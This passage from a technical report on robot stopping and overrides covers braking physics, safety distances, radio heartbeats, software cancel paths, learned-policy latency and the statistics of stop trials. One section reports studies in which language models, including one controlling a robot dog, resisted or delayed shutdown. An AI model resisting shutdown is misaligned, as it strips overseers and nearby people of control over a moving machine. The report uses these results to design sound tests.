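If the brakes supply a fixed force, a heavier load slows down more gradually. Increasing the moving mass by half would reduce the deceleration in the example from 2.5 to 1.67 m/s² and increase the braking distance from 0.20 to 0.30 metres. The distance travelled before braking starts would stay the same.

For a wheeled robot, floor friction may set the limit instead. Slowing at 2.5 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of about 0.25 between the tyres and the floor. If a spill reduces it to 0.15, the robot can slow at only about 1.5 m/s² and needs 0.33 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, however strong its brakes are. Friction also limits how hard the robot can brake before an unsecured load slides. If the coefficient between a tray and the robot's deck is below 0.25, the tray would slide forward during a stop at 2.5 m/s². Braking harder to avoid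 hitting the colleague in front of the robot could therefore throw glass at her.

How far a robot arm travels before it stops depends on its posture and on whether it is swinging up or down. Manufacturers usually give the stopping distance of a rotating joint in degrees, and 20 degrees of overrun moves a gripper 35 centimetres if it is a metre from the joint but only 12 centimetres if it is a third of a metre away. A stretched arm is also harder to stop, because a load's resistance to a change in rotation grows with the square of its distance from the joint, so it is nine times as large at three times the distance. Gravity helps to stop an arm that is swinging up and works against the brakes when it is swinging down.

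The test in *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, another robot manual, combines several of these conditions. The arm is fully extended, carries its maximum load of 6 kilograms and turns at 180 degrees per second. At that rate, a point one metre from the joint would move at 3.1 metres per second, more than twelve times the ISO 10218 reduced-speed limit of 0.25 metres per second.

Wear matters most in a category 0 stop, where the mechanical brakes, rather than the motors used in a controlled stop, slow the arm. *Robot stopping distances according to ISO 10218-1*, a product specification, states that category 0 distances can vary with the individual brakes and the friction in the joints. Two arms of the same model may therefore stop differently even when new. Hot brake linings may grip less, and warm grease lets a joint turn more freely, so an arm that has worked all afternoon may need longer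 to stop than it did in a morning test.

Engineers can simulate some of this. *Simulation of the stopping behavior of industrial robots* (2010) presents a model of a braking arm that includes the brake's transition between sliding and sticking, and evaluates it with measurements from a KUKA robot. A model can cover thousands of combinations of load and posture that nobody has time to test. But it can't determine the condition of a particular robot's brakes, so the owner needs to repeat the physical test over the robot's life and treat a stopping time that increases from year to year as a sign of wear.

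### From stopping time to floor space

A light curtain is useful only if the robot stops before a person who has walked through it can reach the robot. ISO 13855 turns the stopping time into a minimum distance between the two. Its 2024 edition uses the formula

S = K·T + D_DS + Z

K is the speed at which the person approaches, and T is the time from detection to the end of the hazardous motion. D_DS is how far someone can reach past the device before it detects them, and Z is any supplementary distance. Ding and colleagues use the older form, S = K·T + C, with C in place of D_DS. They set K at 1,600 mm per second for a walking person and 2,000 mm per second for a reaching hand. For a light curtain, they calculate C as 8(d − 14), where d is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres, roughly the thickness of the thinnest object it reliably detects.

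Suppose a light curtain has a detection capability of 30 mm and the robot needs 0.6 seconds in total to stop. A person walks 960 mm in that time, and the reach allowance adds 128 mm, so with no supplement the curtain must stand at least 1,088 mm from the hazard. If the total time rises to 1.0 second, the distance becomes 1,728 mm. A scanner that monitors the floor needs a larger reach allowance because someone standing at the edge of its field can lean forward over it.

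Each extra tenth of a second of stopping time means the curtain has to be 16 centimetres farther from the robot. Replacing the category 0 stop on axis 1 of ABB's arm with the category 1 stop would move the curtain back by 32 centimetres, and Epson's allowance for a single failure would move it back by 80. A factory short of space has a strong reason to prefer a low stopping-time figure, even one from a lightly loaded test that doesn't match its own robot.

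This calculation treats the hazard as fixed, for instance at the furthest point a caged arm can reach. If a robot can drive or swing towards the person, its own travel counts as well. Speed and separation monitoring, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as preventing contact by limiting the robot's speed and keeping it far enough from people, uses a longer sum. *Safe physical HRI* gives it as

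S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r and S_s are the distances the robot covers in those two phases, C is the reach allowance, and the last two terms account for uncertainty about where the person and the robot are. For the mobile manipulator at 1 metre per second, the first three terms are 0.96, 0.20 and 0.20 metres, which total 1.36 metres. At 2 metres per second, they total 2.80 metres.

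Because stopping distance depends on speed, a system that always keeps the distance needed at top speed will stop the robot far too often. *An experimental evaluation of robot stopping approaches for improving fluency* tested alternatives with a Franka arm and 27 volunteers, who repeatedly walked into its workspace along set paths. Continuously adjusting the safety zones made the collaboration more fluent. But the person's safety then depends on a stopping time that software recalculates as the arm moves, and an underestimate reduces the gap between the person and the robot.

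### Robots that have to balance

All of this assumes that a robot without power will come to rest and stay there, but a walking humanoid would fall over. An ordinary machine's safe state lasts without energy or computation, while a humanoid needs both to stay standing, a difference that Ding and colleagues call the fail-passive gap. They tentatively compare their stop with category 1, but it looks closer to category 2 because the power stays on to hold the robot upright.

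Zero speed is therefore a poor definition of "stopped" for these robots, because a test that measured only speed could record a humanoid's fall as a quick stop. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, require the robot to reach a stable standing posture within a time limit, without falling, hitting anything forbidden or exceeding its joint limits on the way. Under such a definition, a tester has to report first the share of stops that succeeded and then how long the successful ones took.

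How quickly a humanoid can stop also depends on when the command arrives. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly. In mid-step, it generally has to place its foot before it can stand still. According to Ding and colleagues, braking too hard can push the robot over, so the shortest possible stop is not the safest. They conclude that the distance to the light curtain must be based on the slowest stop, which begins on one leg. In their worst-case total of 1.1 seconds, a person at walking speed covers 1.76 metres, more than the 1.5-metre width of the robot's whole workspace. Because the humanoid may be walking towards the curtain at the same time, they restrict its speed and the points it may walk to.

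ISO has a project, ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots that rely on active control for stability. Ding and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that there was still no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids. Manufacturers therefore have no equivalent of Annex H that specifies which gaits, speeds and points in the step to test.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to stop the Unitree G1. In simulation, the controller was started from 179,650 postures and speeds taken from recordings of human movement, and it brought the robot to a stable stand in 96.4 per cent of cases. Success stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the limit for recovery was about 2 to 3 metres per second.

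An average like this depends on when the tester presses the button, and pressing it only during calm walking would reveal almost nothing about how the stop performs during dangerous movements. In another simulation, Long and colleagues used 59 movement clips, including walking, dancing, fighting and running, and triggered the stop ten times per clip, near the riskiest moment. The stop never failed in 45 of the clips, but in five others it failed at least seven times out of ten. The robot's own estimate of the danger predicted these failures well. The stop failed in 9 of 510 trials in the clips with low scores and in all 30 trials in those with the highest.

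Sun and colleagues found a different kind of failure in a factory task, in which a simulated G1 picked an object from a conveyor, carried it away and put it down. They sampled 12,564 moments evenly from 54 runs and found that a stop would have ended in a fall or a collision at 28.7 per cent of them. In most of these failures, the robot was standing still and its upper body hit something during the stop. The stopping posture, with both arms raised beside the body, created the hazard when the robot was reaching over the conveyor.

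They trained a monitor to recognize these moments in advance. On five new runs recorded with a real G1, it identified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe moments and 70.0 per cent of the safe ones. The team labelled the recorded states by replaying them in a simulator and triggering the stop there, so these figures do not come from physical stops. Better grip shortens a wheeled robot's stop, but it can make a humanoid tip over because its feet no longer slide a little. For this reason, the monitor's accuracy on unsafe moments fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent when the researchers increased the simulated friction.

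Sun and colleagues claim that accuracy above 99 per cent on unsafe moments satisfies SIL 2, a reliability grade for safety functions. At the setting that reached this accuracy in simulation, the monitor correctly classified only 62 per cent of safe moments as safe. The accuracy figure also does not measure how often the monitor's sensors or computer would fail. Three of the Siemens researchers who worked on the monitor also co-wrote the paper by Ding and colleagues, which concludes that such a monitor cannot by itself support certification.

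### Sitting down or cutting the power

The best argument for cutting power immediately is that it works even when the robot's software doesn't. If a fault in the balance controller caused the emergency, a command to sit down relies on that same controller. A switch that disconnects the motors works without the controller, and engineers already know how to certify such switches. Cutting the power also ends any force the motors exert on a person caught in the robot's arms.

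But the fall may hurt someone, and the person who needs the robot to stop is often within its reach. The restaurant employees in Cupertino were holding a dancing humanoid when they tried to stop it. If its motors had lost power then, the employees could have had to support its weight.

A controlled sit-down avoids the fall and, unlike a standing halt, leaves the robot in a posture where its power can be cut safely. But it takes longer than a power cut and needs clear floor space. It also moves the legs and hips when someone may be pressed against them, much as the raised arms hit the conveyor in Sun and colleagues' simulation.

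A robot can choose between an upright stop and damping according to its state. Long and colleagues' system attempts an upright stop only when two separate estimates both indicate that it will work. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement but no longer hold the robot up. The system wrongly approved 3.89 per cent of the stops that were bound to fail, and 99.78 per cent of the stops it approved succeeded. If both rates describe the 179,650 simulated starts, it approved only about 65 per cent of the stops that would have succeeded, and the robot would have gone down unnecessarily in the rest. Whether that is too cautious depends on who is standing nearby, which the robot's joint sensors can't detect.

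For a humanoid that works near people, the better design is probably a sit-down with a time limit that the robot's main software can't extend. Power goes off when the robot is seated or the time runs out, whatever its posture. This keeps the certifiable switch as the last resort and makes falls the exception. The limit has to be long enough for a healthy robot to sit down from mid-step, but a longer limit lets a faulty robot keep moving for longer. To set the limit, manufacturers need to measure how long sitting down takes from the worst moments of the gait and what share of attempts end in a fall.

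## Overrides sent through software, radio links and language

A wired emergency stop uses a closed circuit that opens when someone presses the button or the cable breaks. The safety controller detects the open circuit and stops the robot. Many override commands have no such circuit and travel as radio messages, requests between programs or sentences that a model has to interpret. If one of these commands is lost, the robot receives the same input as if nobody had given an order.

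### Radio stops and heartbeats

A heartbeat turns a lost link into a stop. If the operator's unit crashes, runs out of battery or leaves radio range, the robot stops when the timeout expires. The worst moment to press the button is just after the unit has sent a heartbeat, if the link fails before the stop message gets through. The robot still receives that last heartbeat and restarts its timer, so

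longest wait before stopping begins = travel time of the last heartbeat + timeout

The braking time comes on top.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* documents such a scheme for Spot, a four-legged robot. A program on a tablet or laptop registers with the robot and checks in at intervals, sending one of three stop levels. NONE allows motor power, SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to stop and sit down before the power goes off, and CUT removes power at once. The motors may run only while every registered program has checked in with NONE within its timeout. According to *Robot Services*, cutting power abruptly makes Spot drop, so Boston Dynamics encourages programmers to use SETTLE_THEN_CUT where possible.

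Each check-in must also answer a number from the robot's previous reply, and a wrong answer does not reset the timer. With a one-way heartbeat, if a congested network delays every message by two seconds but delivers them in order, each message still resets the timer, and the robot acts on two-second-old permission. When the program must wait for the robot's number before answering, a slow link lengthens the gap between valid check-ins, and the robot stops once the round trip takes longer than the timeout.

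The client software can also delay a stop. In the Python code from Boston Dynamics (2023), the program checks in with the robot at intervals of one-third of the timeout by default, and each check-in allows the robot to keep moving. The code handles only one message at a time, so a stop press has to wait for any check-in already in progress, which can take a whole timeout if no reply comes. The robot's own timer still limits the delay to roughly one timeout.

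The protection that gives depends on the timeout. Spot's main stop endpoint accepts timeouts of up to 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours, and since software version 3.3 the robot can operate without the stop service. Mecademic's *ConnectionWatchdog*, a command for the company's robots, accepts timeouts from one millisecond to nearly 50 days. A tester should read the timeout from the robot under test and then cut the link to check it.

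When the link works, the delay can be very short. The radio stop on the *Athena* rescue robot took 8 ms on average with a clear view at 12 metres and 33 ms through a building wall, where the slowest of 1,000 trials took 128 ms. With only LoRa, the robot's slower backup radio, the average was 249 ms. The robot halts if it receives no message for 300 ms. The faster radios send six messages in that time, but LoRa sends fewer than three, at about nine a second, so a few lost messages are enough to halt the robot when it relies on the backup.

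Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time*, sent an emergency stop signal through a short-range industrial radio and a private 5G network to a controller and back. Over 14,580 measurements, the response took 66.8 ms on average and 113.5 ms at most. They added the slowest result for each part of the chain to get 149.6 ms, and from that derived a safety distance of 0.3 metres for a hand moving at 2 metres per second. That distance excludes braking, because the timing ended at an electrical output. If the robot were the small ABB arm that needs 0.43 seconds for a controlled stop, the hand would travel almost 1.2 metres before the robot stopped. The equipment was also stationary, about 7 metres from the antenna with a clear line of sight, and few mobile robots operate in such conditions.

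A short timeout limits the delay but also stops the robot when nobody has pressed anything. Suppose a unit sends 20 heartbeats a second over a link that loses one message in a hundred at random, and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second.

| Timeout | Losses in a row that stop the robot | Needless stops | Distance walked during the timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 ms | 1 | About 710 an hour | 12 cm |
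| 125 ms | 2 | About 7 an hour | 20 cm |
| 175 ms | 3 | One in 14 hours | 28 cm |
| 225 ms | 4 | One in 58 days | 36 cm |

If messages are lost independently of each other, each extra 50 ms of timeout makes needless stops a hundred times rarer and requires 8 more centimetres of floor space. But real links tend to lose messages in bursts, for instance when a robot drives behind a steel rack. If the link drops out for 400 ms once an hour, every timeout in the table produces a needless stop every hour.

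*Athena*'s 300 ms is long by industrial standards. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes handheld control panels that send a message every 4 to 8 ms, with timeouts typically below 30 ms and sometimes below 10 ms. With a message every 8 ms and a 10 ms timeout, a single lost message stops the machine. Industrial Production's *Wireless data exchange* reports that delay peaks on 5G networks often cause emergency stops in driverless factory vehicles. Ding and colleagues allowed up to 192 ms on their humanoid's link, but they kept the robot within range of a single access point and left measuring the rate of needless stops to a later study. A robot that moves between access points would probably need a longer timeout.

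A safety protocol's retry limit can also affect how long equipment waits. In *Preliminary experimental evaluation of time synchronization parameters in openSAFETY*, Zafar, Biondi and colleagues (2026) ran a safety protocol over Wi-Fi while deliberately delaying messages and discarding 30 per cent of them. The devices usually synchronized their clocks within 30 ms, but with a badly chosen retry limit this sometimes took more than 2.5 seconds. When the team calculated the limit from the link's timing, synchronization took at most about 0.8 seconds. They note that long synchronization delays may not make the system less safe but can keep equipment in its safe state, where it does no work.

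Staff who have to restart a robot several times a shift will want to lengthen the timeout or switch it off. A graded response reduces that temptation. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, Spot records an event after 10 seconds without contact, starts to return along its route after 15, cuts motor power after 25 and shuts down after 60. Those times suit an inspection robot alone in a tunnel. Near people, a robot would have to respond within a fraction of a second, perhaps by slowing down, and stop fully soon after.

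### Cancel requests between programs

ROS 2 is widely used open-source middleware that passes messages between a robot's programs. A long job, such as carrying a tray to another room, usually runs as a ROS 2 "action". To end it early, another program sends a cancel request, which the program running the job can accept or reject. Acceptance means only that the job has begun to wind down. The program reports "canceled" later, when its code determines that the job has ended.

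Suppose a technician taps "Cancel" on a tablet and the acceptance comes back after 25 ms. The job's program checks for cancellations ten times a second, so it may take up to another 100 ms to act. It then has to withdraw the path it already sent to the motion controller, and the arm needs 400 ms to brake. The tablet could correctly show a response time of 25 ms for a stop that took more than half a second. If the programmer forgot to pass the cancellation on to the motion controller, the job could end as "canceled" while the arm completes the whole movement, and only an instrument that observes the arm would detect the error.

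The longest delays come from programs that can't read the request while they run a job. If a program uses a single thread and runs the job as one long function, it can't process a cancellation until that function returns. A technician who cancels five seconds into a thirty-second job would wait the remaining 25 seconds, by which time the robot would have finished the job. A test with a two-second job could miss this problem because the wait for the function to return would be at most two seconds.

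Ordinary commands also wait in queues. If a program handles ten speed commands a second and ten old ones are waiting, a stop command behind them takes effect a second late. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) recommends choosing the queue size carefully and, in some applications, discarding old commands in favour of new ones. But a queue that keeps only the newest message can lose a stop. If the planner sends its next speed command a few milliseconds after the operator's stop, the new command may replace the stop before any program reads it.

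Robots therefore need a rule for which source takes priority. A common solution is a small program that receives speed commands from every source and forwards only those from the highest-ranking active source. If that program has a half-second timeout, after which it treats a silent source as inactive, and the operator's tablet sends "speed zero" once, the planner regains control half a second later. To prevent this, the stop has to stay in force until a person releases it. A tester can detect the fault by leaving the planner running after the stop and watching the robot for at least several times the length of that timeout.

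The field notes also report that, during early tests, a robot drove out of radio range just before it would have received a stop command, and the motor controller kept executing the last command it had. The researchers concluded that software alone was not enough and that the motor controller board needed a watchdog, a timer that stops the motors when commands cease. They also made standing still the default, so the operator had to hold down a button to keep the robot moving. Boston Dynamics similarly advises Spot's programmers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if their program fails.

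### Policies that choose several actions at once

Many learned policies turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Because the policy is often too slow to run at every control step, each run produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot then carries out. A new instruction normally takes effect only at the next run, so the robot may first finish movements chosen under the old instruction.

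Let n be the number of actions the robot carries out between runs, f the number of actions per second and L the time one run takes. In the simplest design, the robot holds still while the model runs, then carries out n actions and runs the model again. In the worst case, an instruction arrives just after a run has begun. It has to wait for that run to end, for the n actions and for the next run:

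longest delay = n/f + 2L

If instructions arrive at random moments, the average delay is n/(2f) + 1.5L. For a model that takes 100 ms per run, this gives:

| Actions between runs | Actions per second | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.4 s | 0.25 s |
| 25 | 50 | 0.7 s | 0.40 s |
| 8 | 10 | 1.0 s | 0.55 s |
| 50 | 50 | 1.2 s | 0.65 s |
| 100 | 50 | 2.2 s | 1.15 s |

In the last case, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second would travel up to 50 centimetres before responding, because it moves for 2.0 of the 2.2 seconds and holds still while the model runs. A robot that computes the next chunk while carrying out the current one avoids the pauses, and its longest delay falls slightly, to n/f + L. In both designs, carrying out the chunk accounts for most of the delay unless the chunk is very short, so a faster computer can shorten only the smaller part. The eight-action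 chunk at ten actions per second also shows that the delay depends on the rate as well as the number of actions.

The simplest way to shorten the delay is to carry out only the first part of each chunk, discard the rest and run the model again. Stopping after 10 of 50 actions cuts the longest delay from 1.2 to 0.4 seconds. But this takes five times as many model runs for the same number of actions, and successive chunks may conflict. One chunk might take the gripper to the left of a vase and the next to the right, which can make the arm hesitate in front of it.

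Another option is to discard the chunk only when a new instruction arrives. The delay then falls to between one and two runs of the model, or 100 to 200 ms in this example, whatever the chunk length. Meanwhile the robot can hold still or continue the old actions. If it continues at 250 millimetres per second, the arm will be 2.5 centimetres from its position in the model's camera image by the time the new chunk is ready. To avoid a jerk, the software can keep the next few old actions and have the model plan from where they end. This is reasonable when someone changes the destination of a tray, but it would be a poor way to stop, because the robot would carry out more of the movement that the person wants to end.

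A stop command shouldn't wait for the model. The motion controller can discard the current chunk of actions and brake, so that chunk length doesn't add to the override latency. It must also reject the next chunk, which the model may already be computing, or the robot will start moving again a moment after it stops. The leftover actions are unsafe to reuse after a pause because the tray and the people nearby may have moved.

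New instructions should reach such a robot at random moments, and the record should show when each chunk began, because testing only while the robot is standing between chunks would measure the best case. The tester also has to check where the arm goes. A policy trained mostly on one task may produce a new chunk promptly but continue with the old task, and a test that measured only delay would count that as a success.

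### Spoken and typed commands

When a language model runs the robot, a spoken command passes through speech recognition and the model before it reaches any of the software described so far. In an invented example, a technician takes 1.5 seconds to say "Stop, put the tray down on the bench". The software waits for 0.6 seconds of silence to confirm that she has finished, then transcribes the sentence in 0.3 seconds. The model takes another 1.2 seconds to produce a new plan. That is 3.6 seconds after her first word, and a base rolling at 1 metre per second has covered 3.6 metres in that time. Measured from her last word, the delay is only 2.1 seconds.

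Typing a command avoids speech recognition, but it usually takes longer than speaking, and the person has to look away from the robot. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may also take much longer to process a complicated correction than a simple order, so a tester needs commands of different lengths.

Most of this delay is unnecessary for the word "stop". A small recognizer that listens only for that word can halt the robot while the person is still speaking, and the model can interpret the rest of the sentence after the robot has stopped. Setting the recognizer's sensitivity involves the same trade-off that operators face in Helander and colleagues' analysis. A recognizer that is too sensitive will halt the robot when someone says "don't stop", while one that is too strict will miss a shout over machine noise. A test should therefore include ordinary conversation near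 the robot as well as commands.

Delay can also change what a sentence seems to refer to. Suppose the technician says "not that cupboard" while the arm is reaching for the left-hand one. If the model receives her words three seconds later with a fresh camera image, the arm may already be at the right-hand cupboard, and "that" will seem to mean the wrong one. To prevent this, the software has to pair her words with an image from the moment she spoke. Other sentences are ambiguous even without a delay. "Leave it" could mean that the robot should put the tray down or stop reaching for it. Asking which she meant is sensible only if the robot holds still while it asks. As with the safe state, the tester should decide before the trial whether a question counts as a correct response.

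A model can receive a clear command in time and still not carry it out. The best figures on how much the wording matters come from a purely digital test, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The researchers gave the model Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and announced partway through that its next step would trigger a shutdown. They ran 1,000 trials with each set of instructions:

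| What the instructions said about shutdown | Trials in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |

Two other models, o3 and o4-mini, each also complied in all 500 trials when given the clearest instructions. All three models date from 2025 and have since been replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The test design is still useful because it included shutdowns that came after the maths was finished. All three models complied with these every time, even without the clearer wording. A robot tested only between jobs could therefore comply every time and still fail when obeying means leaving a job unfinished.

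The compliance rate also depends on what counts as failure. Google DeepMind counted any step other than immediate compliance, even if the model complied soon afterwards. Palisade Research, whose experiment Google DeepMind adapted, had counted only successful sabotage of the shutdown. The stricter count is more useful for a robot near people, because a model that continues its task for ten seconds before obeying lets the robot keep moving during that time.

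Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten physical trials are too few to give a precise rate. Google DeepMind attributes the resistance in its digital test to unclear instructions rather than a survival drive. However, Palisade found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in its simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

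The cause makes no immediate difference to someone standing next to the robot, but it does affect the remedy, because better instructions would help with one cause and might do little about the other. Testers can't predict which wording an anxious bystander will use, so they need to test language commands with many phrasings, given in the middle of a task. Even a perfect score would apply only to the model, instructions and phrasings tested, and a software update could change the model and instructions overnight.

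### A stop path outside the planner

A planner stuck in a loop won't process a cancel request, and a model that has misinterpreted the task may misinterpret the correction too. A stop path that the planner can't delay, overwrite or switch off still works in these cases. On *Athena*, for example, the motor-enable signal runs by wire through buttons on the arm, so pressing one cuts the power even if the microcontroller on the stop board has failed.

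Engineers can also estimate how reliable such hardware is. Ding and colleagues cite a conventional emergency stop design in which two monitored switches cut the motor power, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. They have no such figure for their humanoid. An ordinary onboard computer receives its stop command, and the balance software must then bring the robot to a standstill. The sensors and safety controller outside the robot can meet a high reliability grade, but that grade does not cover the robot's own response.

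The separate software layer that Qin and colleagues propose gives some of the same independence, and engineers can test and change it without retraining the robot's model. In a simulation, it reduced unsafe continuation from 100 to 22.2 per cent. The layer is useful for rules like "ask before opening this cupboard", which no stop circuit can enforce. But if it runs on the same computer as the planner, one crash can disable both the layer and the planner.

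The circuit can only stop the robot, so any change of task still needs the planner. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that dependable control can't determine whether a goal is appropriate or authorized. Cutting the power also doesn't transfer control to a new operator. On Spot, a program has to acquire a lease, which gives it the right to command the robot. A new operator would need that lease, a working connection and an idea of what the robot was doing.

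The two paths can work together if each task change or takeover has a deadline. The technician's tablet sends "slow down and go to the bench", and if the robot hasn't slowed to the ordered speed within a second, the safety controller stops it. This limits how long the robot can fail to respond to the order, even if the planner has crashed. The safety controller can check speed, position and elapsed time, but not whether the robot is heading for the right bench, so the technician still has to watch where it goes.

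## Turning override trials into a claim about reliability

Suppose a supplier promises that a mobile manipulator will obey a stop command within 0.5 seconds in 99 per cent of cases. To check this, a tester needs a start event and an end event for timing the response, and a list of the conditions in which the promise holds. The tester also needs enough trials, because a robot that ignores one command in five still has about an 11 per cent chance of obeying ten in a row.

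### Ignored commands have no latency

A robot's compliance rate and its latency on the commands it obeys are separate results. If one robot obeys all 100 stop commands in an average of 0.4 seconds, and another obeys only 70 of 100 but averages 0.2 seconds on those, a ranking by average latency puts the second robot first. A software update could even improve a robot's average latency by making it ignore commands it used to obey slowly.

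An ignored command still gives the tester some information, because the robot was moving when the trial ended. This makes it a censored trial, one whose latency is known only to exceed the waiting time. In an invented test, a technician presses stop ten times and watches the arm for up to five seconds each time. It stops in seven trials, after 0.28, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.95 seconds. In another trial she cuts the main power at 0.60 seconds because the arm is about to hit a shelf. In the last two, the arm is still moving after five seconds. The average depends on what she does with the three trials that have no stop:

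| Treatment of the three trials | Average latency |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.44 s |
| Enter them as zero | 0.31 s |
| Enter the time at which each trial ended | 1.37 s |

Leaving out the commands the robot ignored hides the failures. Entering them as zeros is worse, because the robot then looks faster the more commands it ignores. Yet Qin and colleagues report zero latency for two systems that ignored every override. The third average depends on how long the technician waited. If she had waited a minute in each of the last two trials, it would have been 12.4 seconds.

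A time-to-response curve avoids all three problems by showing the share of trials in which the robot has stopped by each moment. Testers usually calculate it with the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time the robot stops in a trial, the tester multiplies the share still moving by the fraction of trials under observation that did not stop at that moment.

| Time after press | Trials under observation | Event | Estimated share stopped |
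|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 s | 10 | Stop | 10% |
| 0.31 s | 9 | Stop | 20% |
| 0.33 s | 8 | Stop | 30% |
| 0.36 s | 7 | Stop | 40% |
| 0.40 s | 6 | Stop | 50% |
| 0.44 s | 5 | Stop | 60% |
| 0.60 s | 4 | Technician cuts the power | 60% |
| 0.95 s | 3 | Stop | 73% |
| 5.00 s | 2 | Both trials end without a stop | 73% |

At 0.95 seconds, one of the three remaining trials ends in a stop, so the share still moving falls by a third, from 40 per cent to 27 per cent. The robot met the 0.5-second deadline in 60 per cent of trials. The curve is flat from 0.95 seconds onwards, which suggests that the last two commands were lost rather than delayed.

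The method assumes that a trial cut short would have continued like the others. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, applied it to 2,031 driver takeovers from an assistance system while closing in on the car ahead. They saw the conflict resolve in 1,021 cases. In 772 others the recording lost track of the car ahead, and they warn that the estimate may be wrong if those losses were related to how serious the conflict was. The technician's power cut raises the same problem, because she intervened when the arm was not stopping. If the arm would never have stopped, the share at 0.95 seconds is 70 per cent, not 73. It is safer to count such an intervention as a failure.

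A robot can also stop because it has finished its movement. If it ignores a stop command and completes the task two seconds later, the encoder shows a standstill that the command did not cause. The movement in each trial therefore has to last longer than the waiting time.

### The slowest stops

Two robots with the same average latency of 0.4 seconds can pose very different risks to a person nearby. One might always take between 0.35 and 0.45 seconds to stop, while the other takes 0.3 seconds in 19 stops out of 20 and 2.3 seconds in the twentieth. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.7 metres in 2.3 seconds.

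For this reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends reporting the worst observed outcomes, their severity, and how much operation the test covered. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), included in Wang and Zhou's review of takeover research, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over in non-urgent situations. A few very long times stretched the distribution, and Eriksson and Stanton argued for publishing all of it.

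The supplier's promise is about the 99th percentile, the time within which the robot obeys 99 per cent of all commands, with ignored commands counted in the total. A robot that ignores 2 per cent of commands has no finite 99th percentile, so a tester can report only that the percentile is longer than the time the tester waited for a response.

Small tests also tend to miss rare, slow stops. In 25 trials, there is a 78 per cent chance that even the slowest stop is faster than the true 99th percentile of stopping time (0.99²⁵ = 0.78). The slowest stop in a test is therefore a poor estimate of the worst case. An upper limit has to come from the design, for instance a hardware timer that cuts the power after one second. Trials can then check whether the timer works.

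### What a clean run of trials shows

Suppose the robot obeys every command in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean run unlikely. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure rate were above the upper bound, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the trials would have been more than 95 per cent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same bound for software that reads invoices, where an error can be as rare and serious as an ignored stop.

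| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 25 trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3 per cent. For n such trials, the limit is roughly 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact minimum as 29 clean trials for a 10 per cent limit, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. To support the supplier's promise with 95 per cent confidence, a tester therefore needs 299 stops, all within 0.5 seconds. If one is slower, the minimum rises to 473.

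The number of trials has to be fixed in advance. A robot that ignores 10 per cent of commands has a 7 per cent chance of passing a run of 25. If the supplier repeats the run up to ten times and reports the first clean one, that chance rises to about one half. Sequential tests allow early stopping without inflating the chance of a false pass, because their thresholds account for repeated looks at the data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a sequential test that compares two robot policies using up to 32 per cent fewer trials than equally accurate alternatives.

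*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which applies the bound to software agents, states that it is not the probability that the next action fails. After ten clean trials the bound is 26 per cent, but someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of failure on the eleventh at 1 in 12. The bound also does not give the chance of a failure over a long period of use. At a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, there is a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one failure in 1,000 actions. At that rate, a company whose robots receive 1,000 stop commands a year should expect five to be ignored.

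When a test contains both successes and failures, the tester needs a confidence interval. Palisade Research's robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials, which gives an exact 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 7 per cent, the robot would resist in three or more of ten trials only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 65 per cent, three or fewer would be just as rare. The result is therefore compatible with both an occasional fault and a robot that resists most of the time. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses another common formula, the Wilson interval, for every possible result in ten trials, and reports 11 to 60 per cent for three in ten.

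These formulas put 2.5 per cent in each tail, whereas the zero-failure bound puts all 5 per cent in one tail. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a two-sided lower limit of 83.2 per cent. The one-sided limit would be 86.1 per cent. A buyer comparing two suppliers should check that both used the same convention.

### Three hundred presses in one afternoon

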